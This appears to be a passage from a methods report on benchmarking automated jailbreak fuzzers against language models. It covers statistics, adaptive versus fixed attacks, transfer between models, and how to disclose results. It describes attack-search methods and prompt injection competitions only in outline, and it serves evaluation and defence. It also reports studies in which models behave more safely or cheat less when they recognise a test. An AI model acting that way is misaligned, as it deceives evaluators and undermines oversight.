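### An example with two tools and three targets

Suppose a tester compares tools A and B on three targets, using 100 goals and a budget of 2,000 queries per campaign. Each tool runs six campaigns on each target, in pairs. The table shows invented results, as the number of goals solved in each campaign:

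| Target | Tool A | Tool B | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62, 55, 66, 58, 64, 61 | 50, 47, 53, 51, 49, 50 | 61 | 50 |
| 2 | 33, 16, 47, 22, 35, 27 | 28, 29, 26, 30, 27, 28 | 30 | 28 |
| 3 | 9, 12, 7, 10, 12, 10 | 17, 15, 18, 14, 16, 16 | 10 | 16 |

The campaign is the unit of repetition, so each target provides six differences between A and B. On target 1 they are 12, 8, 13, 7, 15 and 11, with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 3.03. The 95% confidence interval is

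mean ± t × standard deviation / √6

where t is 2.57 for six pairs. This gives 11 ± 3.2. The same calculation for the other targets produces these results:

| Target | Mean difference (A − B) | 95% interval | A₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7.8 to 14.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −10.8 to 14.8 | 0.54 |
| 3 | −6 | −9.2 to −2.8 | 0.00 |

Tool A is better on target 1, tool B is better on target 3, and the results on target 2 are inconclusive. On average across the three targets, A solves 33.7 goals and B solves 31.3. A reader who saw only this average would choose A, even if their own system resembled target 3.

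A single campaign is not enough, as the results on target 2 show. The third pair alone would put A ahead by 21 goals, and the second alone would put B ahead by 13. A tool's results can vary this much if it depends on finding one good template early, because that template then solves many goals at once.

For the same reason, the tester can't treat the goals within a campaign as separate experiments. Six campaigns with 100 goals each provide 600 outcomes per tool. If these were independent, the interval for target 2 would be about ±5 goals. The true uncertainty is ±12.8 goals, because outcomes within a campaign are correlated. Treating each of the 2,000 queries as a separate trial would be an even worse mistake.

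The paired design also affects how many campaigns the tester needs. A permutation test for pairs reverses the sign of each difference at random. Five pairs allow 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. Six pairs lower it to 2/64, or 0.03. Six is therefore the minimum for a p-value below 0.05, and ten would be much better.

### Would other goals give the same result?

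The intervals in the example describe what would happen if the tester repeated the campaigns with the same 100 goals. Readers usually want to know how the tools would do on harmful requests in general, so the choice of goals is a second source of uncertainty.

Testing two fuzzing tools, A and B, on the same goals removes some of the effect of chance on the comparison. Some goals are hard for any tool, and if A happened to get more of them than B, A would look worse than it is.

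The remaining concern is that A may suit these particular goals better than B does. To estimate how much the choice of goals matters for target 1, the tester calculates for each goal the share of A's campaigns that solved it minus the share of B's. The average of these 100 differences is 0.11, the same 11 points as before. If their standard deviation is 0.40, the standard error from the choice of goals is 0.40 / √100 = 0.04, or 4 points, compared with 1.2 points from the variation between campaigns. Together they give a standard error of √(4² + 1.2²) ≈ 4.2 points and an interval from roughly 3 to 19 points. Tool A is still ahead, but the interval is more than twice as wide. To narrow it, the tester would need more goals, because running more campaigns would hardly help.

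A simpler method is to draw a new random set of 100 goals for each pair of campaigns. The six differences then vary with both the campaigns and the goals, so the ordinary interval accounts for both. However, experts have to review 600 goals instead of 100.

Neither method extends the result to other targets, because three models are too few to represent all the others. Even 35 programs were not always enough when Paaßen and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on random selections from their 42 programs. Some selections of 35 put FairFuzz ahead of AFL++, and others put it behind. A language-model benchmark with a handful of targets should report each one separately.

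### Settings and seeds

Researchers usually know their own tool better than its rivals and may tune it more carefully. In the DARWIN paper, the version of MOpt-AFL used for comparison may have been missing some of its mutations by mistake. MOpt-AFL did much better when Schloegel and colleagues tested it. They also changed a setting for DARWIN after its developers pointed out that FuzzBench was running it with an option that slowed its progress.

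Each tool should get the same tuning budget, and its developers should have a chance to check the configuration. Tuning has to use separate goals from the test, because picking the best of many settings on the test goals would inflate the score, just as picking the best template does. The settings then stay fixed for every campaign in the comparison. Ideally, tuning also uses a separate target model, since settings tuned on the test target may overfit to it.

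Seeds are harder to equalise because some tools cannot use the same ones. GPTFuzzer needs templates with a slot for the goal, Papillon starts with an empty pool, and TemplateFuzz changes the markup around the conversation. Software fuzzers have similar limits. Eight of the 150 papers gave different seeds to different fuzzers, three of them because of how a fuzzer was designed or because it could not process some inputs. Schloegel and colleagues accept that this can be valid if the paper explains it.

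The tester can run two comparisons. The first gives the same seeds to every tool that can use them, and shows which tool searches better. The second lets each tool use its own seeds, counts the effort of preparing them, and shows which tool works better overall. A tool that loses the first comparison because its search is mediocre could still win the second if its seeds are excellent.

In both cases, the tester should send the seeds to the target unchanged before the search begins and report how many goals they solve. This separates what the fuzzer achieved from what it started with, and shows whether the seeds are too good for a useful comparison. When Metzman and colleagues started their fuzzers from large collections of inputs produced by years of earlier fuzzing, even the worst fuzzer covered 97% as much code as the best, compared with 86% in the main experiment.

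Weak seeds can also change the ranking. Without seeds, the fuzzer libFuzzer rose from eighth to fourth place in FuzzBench. A careful comparison of language-model fuzzers would therefore include at least two seed sets, one of them minimal, such as a template that contains only the slot for the goal.

### What a fair comparison costs

The example above needs 36 campaigns and 72,000 queries. At one cent per query, the targets would cost $720, not counting the helper models and judges. Testing ten tools on ten targets, with ten campaigns for each pairing, would need 2 million queries and cost $20,000. By comparison, Metzman and colleagues estimate that a well-run test of ten software fuzzers on 20 programs costs a little over $2,000 on Google's cloud service.

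Labelling replies by hand may cost more than running the queries. With 200 labelled replies for each combination of tool and target, the small example needs 1,200 labels and the large one needs 20,000. At two minutes per reply, one reviewer would need about 670 hours to label the large example.

A tester who lacks the resources for this should drop some tools or targets before reducing the number of campaigns. Cutting the query budget is risky, because a tool that starts slowly may run out of queries before it catches up. In Magma's 24-hour tests of software fuzzers, honggfuzz was the fastest at triggering bugs, but in the seven-day tests MOpt-AFL triggered 11 more that honggfuzz never did.

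### What does not carry over

Magma can report that fuzzers triggered 43 of 118 bugs because Hazimeh and colleagues inserted the bugs themselves and know the total. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's weaknesses, so a tester can count how many goals a tool achieved but can't calculate what share of the weaknesses it found. Language model fuzzing also has no equivalent of reaching a bug without triggering it, so a refused prompt gives little indication of whether the fuzzer was close.

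A developer could plant weaknesses by training a model to comply whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, so the tester would know exactly what there was to find. But this would repeat the mistake of LAVA-M, because it would favor the tools that are best at finding hidden phrases, and real jailbreaks may work quite differently. Using an old open-weight model with well-documented jailbreaks is closer to Magma's approach. The tester could remove those jailbreaks from the seeds and count how many each tool rediscovers, although the helper models might still know them from their training data.

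LLM fuzzing also lacks a test target that stays the same. FuzzBench can fix the version of every program, so a researcher can add a new fuzzer years later and compare it with the old results. A hosted model may change within weeks. Running two tools side by side makes the comparison fair at the time, but anyone who adds a third tool later has to rerun the first two.

An open-weight model can stay unchanged, but it becomes less relevant as safeguards improve. Software benchmarks age too. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team updated the programs in their benchmark, 57 of its 138 bugs no longer fitted the new code. They repaired most of these and dropped 11, leaving 127. They could repair the bugs because they knew what each one was and which lines of code it needed.

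In language model fuzzing, the tools can change as well as the targets. GPTFuzzer changed when later researchers replaced ChatGPT as its helper model. Once a provider retires a helper model, nobody can run the original tool, even if its code is public. A benchmark meant to last therefore needs helper models with public weights.

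## What a campaign that finds nothing shows

A campaign that finds no jailbreaks puts an upper limit on how often the target fails under one kind of attack, but it cannot show that the target has no weaknesses. For example, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", and three weeks later it reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in another *System Card* (2026). How reassuring such a result is depends on how many trials were run, how independent they were, and whether the search would have found a weakness if one existed.

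### The 3/n bound

In what follows, a failure is a failure of the safeguards, and a clean result is one with no failures. Suppose every trial has the same independent chance p of producing a failure. A campaign of n trials then comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%, since clean results would be rarer still at any higher rate. Solving for p gives

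upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good when n is above about 30. If a campaign of 500 trials finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, or one in 167. With 100,000 trials, the bound is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. At that rate, a million similar prompts would still produce about 30 harmful replies.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the prompts that this fuzzer generates, on this target, as counted by this judge. If the judge recognises only 60% of real failures, 500 trials with no recorded failures put the true rate below 1% instead of 0.6%.

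Engineers use the same reasoning to certify equipment. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) lists mechanical and electrical engineering as typical fields for it, and notes that developers may have already tuned a system to pass. Retraining a language model on the tester's prompts would have the same effect.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

The 3/n bound does not tell a reader how much to change an existing opinion about the target. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, that the risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

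[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The harm rate is the chance that one trial produces a harmful reply. It is p if the risk is elevated and rp if the risk is acceptable, where the improvement ratio r is between 0 and 1. The number of independent trials is n. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, which makes the acceptable harm rate half the elevated one. The reader multiplies the prior odds that the risk is elevated by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds.

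Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits. One bit halves or doubles the odds, two bits change them by a factor of four, and zero bits leave them alone. The table gives the evidence from a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, for a reader who starts with a 50% belief that the risk is elevated:

| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Harm rate if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Evidence in bits | Belief afterwards |
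|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.78 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 1.88 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.375 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 0.038 | 49% |

If the harm rate were 1%, 520 trials would produce about five failures, so finding none would be surprising. The chance of finding none is 59% at a rate of 0.1% and 77% at 0.05%, so such a result does little to distinguish between those two rates.

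A clean test needs roughly ln F / (p × (1 − r)) trials to shift the odds by a factor of F. For a factor of ten, Kaur calculates 458 trials at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The right factor depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

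Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can move the odds under a fixed budget. With 100,000 trials and r at 0.5, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

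### Tools that break everything

The same analysis covers fuzzers and human attackers. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Each clean trial then provides

log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean campaign provides 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the success rate against safe models is 85% instead, a clean campaign provides only 0.58 bits, and five provide 2.92. If both rates are 90%, a clean campaign provides no information.

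A tool that breaks nearly every model will occasionally fail by bad luck, and it is hardly more likely to fail on a safe model than on an unsafe one. All three of these tools have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone cannot show how much evidence of safety a clean result provides. A lenient judge can make an otherwise good tool's clean results uninformative, because false positives on safe models raise q₀.

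The tester can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. The weaker models in FAR.AI's tests played a similar role for its result on Claude Fable 5, which gave only a lower bound on cost. But a few control campaigns leave q₁ very uncertain. If a fuzzer succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the control, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If q₀ is 10%, one clean campaign could then lower the odds that the model has the weakness by a factor of anywhere from 2 to more than 350.

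Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the tester already knows to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ instead, which makes the clean result look weaker than it may be.

### What counts as one trial

Both the 3/n bound and Kaur's formulas assume independent trials. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial would have to start from scratch with another operator or random seed. By this count, ten campaigns that find nothing show with 95% confidence only that a campaign's chance of success is below 26%, however many queries each one used. For a single such campaign, the bound is 95%.

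Kaur's rule seems too strict for fuzzers that learn only from successes. Until GPTFuzzer finds a successful prompt, it keeps mutating the initial seeds much as a fixed program would. Each query can then count as a trial, provided the target's replies are independent. Five hundred queries without a success would put the average failure rate below 0.6% for mutants of those seeds on those goals. A fuzzer that rewrites its prompt after every refusal adapts even during a campaign that finds nothing, so Kaur's rule applies to it in full.

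Generalising to other seeds weakens the bound, because mutants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians allow for such clusters with this formula:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose 500 prompts come from 20 seeds, with 25 prompts from each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number of trials is 500 / 3.4, or 147, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model that includes the clustering directly. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a campaign that finds nothing because every outcome is the same. The tester has to measure ρ on a weaker target or assume a cautious value.

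Published results often leave out the information this correction needs. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five replies from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, but readers cannot calculate the rate per reply because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one binary harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information about dependence.

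### Unknown rates and untried attacks

Kaur's calculation requires a harm rate, which is usually what the tester wants to find out. She took her rates from published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". A tester can avoid depending on one guess by reporting the evidence at several rates, as in the table above.

The result also depends on the starting odds, and an even chance of a weakness may be too low. Given AISI's record of finding jailbreaks, a reader might reasonably start with a 95% belief that a new system has a weakness. With Kaur's better pair of rates, 0.9 and 0.1, a campaign that finds nothing would reduce that belief to 68%.

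A more serious limitation is that attackers don't have to use the tester's fuzzer. If an odd phrasing defeats the target every time but the fuzzer produces it only once in a million prompts, a campaign of 100,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. The resulting bound of 0.003% would be correct for the fuzzer's prompts, but an attacker who knew the phrasing would succeed on every attempt. The same gap appeared between OpenAI's automated search and AISI's experts on GPT-5.6.

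Kaur also compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. It doesn't show how well they represent real attacks, which matters more here, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to find out.

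### Models that recognise a test

A clean result would also mislead if the target behaved more safely because it recognised the test. Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged transcripts of both. Given one random transcript of each kind, they rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether models recognise tests unprompted.

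Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 replies from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it reasoned that the user was testing its safety. These are correlations, and an especially blatant request could prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the 55 requests because they aroused the most suspicion. When each request gets equal weight, the 34.7% rises to 38.8% and the 79.8% falls to 73.6%.

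Experiments that manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested have given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests.

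The effect can also run in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

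Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line that told Claude Fable 5.2 its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Claude Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which an outside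 evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Most of this evidence is about how models behave, and the threat to jailbreak tests may be smaller. An attacker's prompts look much like a fuzzer's, so a model that becomes cautious when it reads a strange template will be cautious with attackers too. The result is misleading if the model reacts to something found only in the tester's prompts, such as goals copied from a public benchmark. A tester can look for this by running the same attack with privately written goals of similar difficulty and comparing the refusal rates.

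Repeating the campaign would not solve the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every campaign as a test and then respond exactly as a safe model would. Even a hundred clean campaigns could then at most halve the odds that the target is unsafe. Kaur argues more generally that if one decision by the model governs its behaviour throughout a test, more trials cannot provide more information than that decision allows.

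### One reproduced failure

A single reproduced failure proves that a weakness exists, however rarely the target fails. Kaur gives its likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report such a failure for a target that can't produce one. If ε is 1%, the finding multiplies the odds that the weakness exists by 100. A campaign that finds nothing barely changes those odds, because a target with a very rare weakness would usually pass too.

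A judge's false positives accumulate over a long campaign, so ε is low only if the tester sends the prompt again and a competent person reads the new replies.

The same failure may provide little evidence about the overall rate, or may even favour the target. If 520 trials produce exactly one failure, Kaur's comparison of 0.1% with 0.05% moves 0.63 bits towards the higher rate. Her comparison of 1% with 0.5% moves 2.77 bits towards the lower rate, because a rate of 1% should have produced about five failures. A developer could fairly cite this result as evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though it also proves that the safeguards can fail.

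## Fixed attack sets, live search and the release of results

A fuzzing benchmark can replay a stored set of attacks on every target or run a new search against each one. Replaying takes little compute and gives every target the same test, but stored attacks become less effective as developers patch and train against them. A live search is a harder test because it adapts to each target's replies. However, each target then faces different inputs, so the result also depends on chance and on how good the search tool is.

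Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, note that live attacks often run under unequal computing budgets and that small changes in their set-up can shift the success rate a lot. With stored attacks, developers run the compute-intensive search only once, when they build the benchmark.

### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

The best evidence for live search comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Search methods tuned to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained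 to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team checked by hand that the attacks were not exploiting the scoring.

These rates do not measure how hard each defence is to break. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case. When they attacked filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which a black-box tester normally cannot see. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

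Automated search missed some weaknesses that people found. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public contest collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the participants, because more than 500 took part and a success by any one of them counted.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. It reports adaptive success rates of up to 50%, whereas they had reached between 71% and 96%. The gap may come partly from the different searches, but the two teams also used different models and test cases. Because of cost, the newer study ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks. It drew those 40 from cases already known to be vulnerable, which probably exaggerates the difference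 between fixed and adaptive attacks.

Live search can also provide some evidence that a defence works. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked replies before the user received them, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. That result may not apply to jailbreaks, because a program can search for a known secret, but harmful advice can take any wording.

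### AI agents that write the search program

Until recently, people designed the search algorithms, but AI agents can now do this too. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave a coding agent a black-box attack program and let it edit the code, keeping the changes that raised a score. In the later part of a run against GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add templates, and 79% when it could rewrite anything. The agent also produced two sets of 200 prompts. On models not used to develop them, one set beat the strongest existing collection by 17 percentage points. Producing both sets cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

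*Claudini* (2026) reports similar progress for white-box attacks, which use a model's weights. Its agents started from more than 30 existing algorithms and devised new ones under a fixed computing budget. On 40 new requests to a safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the best existing one. Most of the gain came from recombining known ideas. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated attack should be the minimum test for any new defence.

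Such agents add another source of variation to a benchmark. Two independent runs in *Claudini* produced quite different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%, and different agents made very different progress on the same task. A benchmark that lets an agent redesign the attack for each target therefore measures both the agent's ability and the target's resistance.

### Stale attacks and overfitting

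A developer can patch a model against the exact prompts in a public attack set without making it much safer. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they wrote new attacks based on general ideas from public jailbreaks instead of copying the originals. Maple and colleagues cite an assessment that most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifetime.

*GPT-Red* (2026) gives some evidence that fixed attack sets age. GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models, and its developers replayed some of its stored attacks on several versions of GPT. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. A real gain in safety could also explain this difference, but only new attacks can show whether that gain extends beyond the attacks developers already know.

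*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) makes such a comparison for guardrails, which are models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Young tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The first two columns of figures show the accuracy he reports for four of them. The last two, calculated from his totals, show the share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught. These shares are ranges because they allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

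| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The accuracy figures exaggerate the problem for some guardrails. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, so a guardrail that allows almost everything gets many of them right but scores much lower on the new set, where nearly every prompt is harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, although it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. The large drops for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B do reflect worse detection of harmful prompts.

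Those two may have learned from the public prompts, but Young says he cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, since many of them place the request in a professional setting where the harm is less obvious. One of his examples asks what protects an organisation against social engineering, and a guardrail might reasonably allow it. For a cleaner test, researchers could write one pool of prompts, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If a later model did much better on the published half, a difference in style could not explain the gap.

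### Ways to combine the two

A benchmark can publish a fixed grammar, which is a list of attack components and rules for combining them, and generate new attacks from it for each edition. Timm and colleagues used 67 components, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and tested every target on the same random sample of 1,000. A developer who patched those 1,000 prompts would gain little on the next draw. The developer could still train on the grammar itself, which would be useful but protect only against attacks of that kind. Combinations that an expert chose were more successful than the random ones but mostly exploited the same weak points. A grammar also leaves out any search that adapts to the target, which Timm and colleagues deferred because of its cost.

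Zhang and colleagues automated the building of new editions of an attack set, so that it can be refreshed periodically. They ran published attack methods on four small open-weight models and selected the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models. When they built a second set that excluded every prompt in the first, only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order in the ranking.

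Success rates on the old and new sets may not be comparable even if the models rank the same on both, because one set may be harder than the other. The tester can measure the difference in difficulty by running both sets on a few unchanged open-weight models. Choosing the most effective prompts can also make models harder to distinguish, because the attacks may succeed against nearly all of them. The set chosen for the highest success rate clearly separated 71% of the pairs of models, compared with 84% for a set that spread its prompts evenly over the goals.

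MLCommons does not disclose which attacks its jailbreak benchmark uses, partly so that developers cannot optimise against them. Each test of a hosted model exposes secret attacks to the model's provider, just as it exposes private goals, so both need replacing over time. The attacks stay secret longest when testers use them on open-weight models that they run privately.

A tester can also freeze the search program, its helper models and its query budget, and run the same procedure against every target, although the prompts will differ. A program that has learned its strategy on one model may also work on others. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that a strategy learned on Llama-3 and applied unchanged to Mistral reached a success rate of 31.2%, compared with 36.3% for one trained on Mistral. A more aggressive strategy kept 98% of its success rate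 on a new target. These are only two transfers, and even a program that transfers well will become outdated as agents produce better ones. The benchmark then needs a new version, and the tester has to rerun the older targets with it.

### Transfer matrices

A transfer matrix combines live search with a comparison on identical inputs. The tester searches each target separately, collects the successful attacks, and replays all of them on every target. Each cell shows how often the attacks found on the row's target worked on the column's target. If ten searches use 2,000 queries each and find 50 successful attacks per target, replaying all 500 attacks on all ten targets takes 5,000 queries, a modest addition to the 20,000 used for searching.

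In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used results from a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They replayed 2,679 successful attacks on those models and two others to measure how well attacks transfer between models. The 44 attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. The attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed set developed only on weak models could therefore make a strong model look nearly perfect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, also found that attacks developed on some models transferred much better than those developed on others.

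The replay changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate during the competition, at 8.5%, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier both had higher rates than Gemini in the replay. The rates in a matrix depend on where the attacks came from. For example, suppose two models, B and C, are equally robust, and attacks work 60% of the time on the model they were found on and 30% of the time on the other. If the tester has 200 attacks from B and 50 from C, the overall success rate is 54% on B and 36% on C. Leaving out each model's own attacks gives 30% for both.

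The diagonal of the matrix, where attacks are rerun on their source model, shows how many of the original successes were repeatable. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed the second time, although the rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. Participants could also adapt a strategy that worked on one model for use on the next, which may make attacks seem more transferable than they are.

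### What to publish

Other researchers need the prompts to repeat an attack, the replies to check the judge, and the full log to recalculate the rates. *JailbreakBench*, which keeps a public store of attacks, lists withheld prompts among the reasons much jailbreak research is not reproducible. But publishing this material also helps attackers, and once developers have blocked the published prompts, nobody can repeat the result on the current service.

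| Policy | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything | Attackers can use the prompts, and developers can train on them |
| Redacted release | The design, scoring rules and totals | Readers have to trust the verdicts |
| Access for vetted researchers | The prompts and replies, if they are approved | Someone has to decide who qualifies, and copies can leak |
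| Hashes, with files held by a third party | That nobody has changed the files | The verdicts remain unchecked until someone opens the files |
| Release after a fix | The prompts, after a delay | The attack no longer works on the original service, but may work elsewhere |

Nasr and colleagues defend publishing their methods and findings, arguing that developers who lack strong tests will deploy defences that only appear to work. Maple and colleagues are more cautious, treating every release as irreversible and judging it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They publish the design, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but withhold the attacks and the code. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed the attack implementations.

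Success rates can be sensitive too, because an attacker can use a table of models and harms to choose which service to try. For indiscriminate weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised them that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to it, and they expect to publish these later. They will release results for individual models only with margins of error, which the current benchmark cannot provide.

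Testers can combine several of these policies. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report and offer the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK and US government AI institutes received all the attacks. Outsiders can ask to have a model tested on the full set. But the 95 public attacks are a poor sample for research on strong models, because the team chose them for failing to transfer to closed models.

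A tester can commit to results without revealing them by publishing a hash of the complete log on the day of the test and depositing the log with an independent organisation. In a dispute, that organisation can open the log and confirm that its hash matches the published one. A hash of a single short prompt is less secure, because anyone who guesses the prompt can confirm the guess, so the tester should add a long random string before hashing. A matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged, so an independent person still has to read the replies to find out whether the attacks succeeded.

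Waiting to publish until the developer has fixed the model works better for attack prompts than for the model's replies. A patch can make a prompt harmless on a hosted service, but working instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the model is fixed. The prompt may also still work on another company's model or on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall. A tester should therefore try each prompt on other current models before publishing it.

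### Reporting jailbreaks to developers

The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a limited time to repair it, and then publishes. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the safety organisation MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argued that AI companies lack a workable version of this. According to them, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated response.

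The existing programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also come with broad non-disclosure agreements. Under OpenAI's terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". A tester who submitted benchmark results through such a programme might be unable to publish them, or even to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks lets anyone report without signing an agreement, publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and inform other developers.

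Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four immediate changes:

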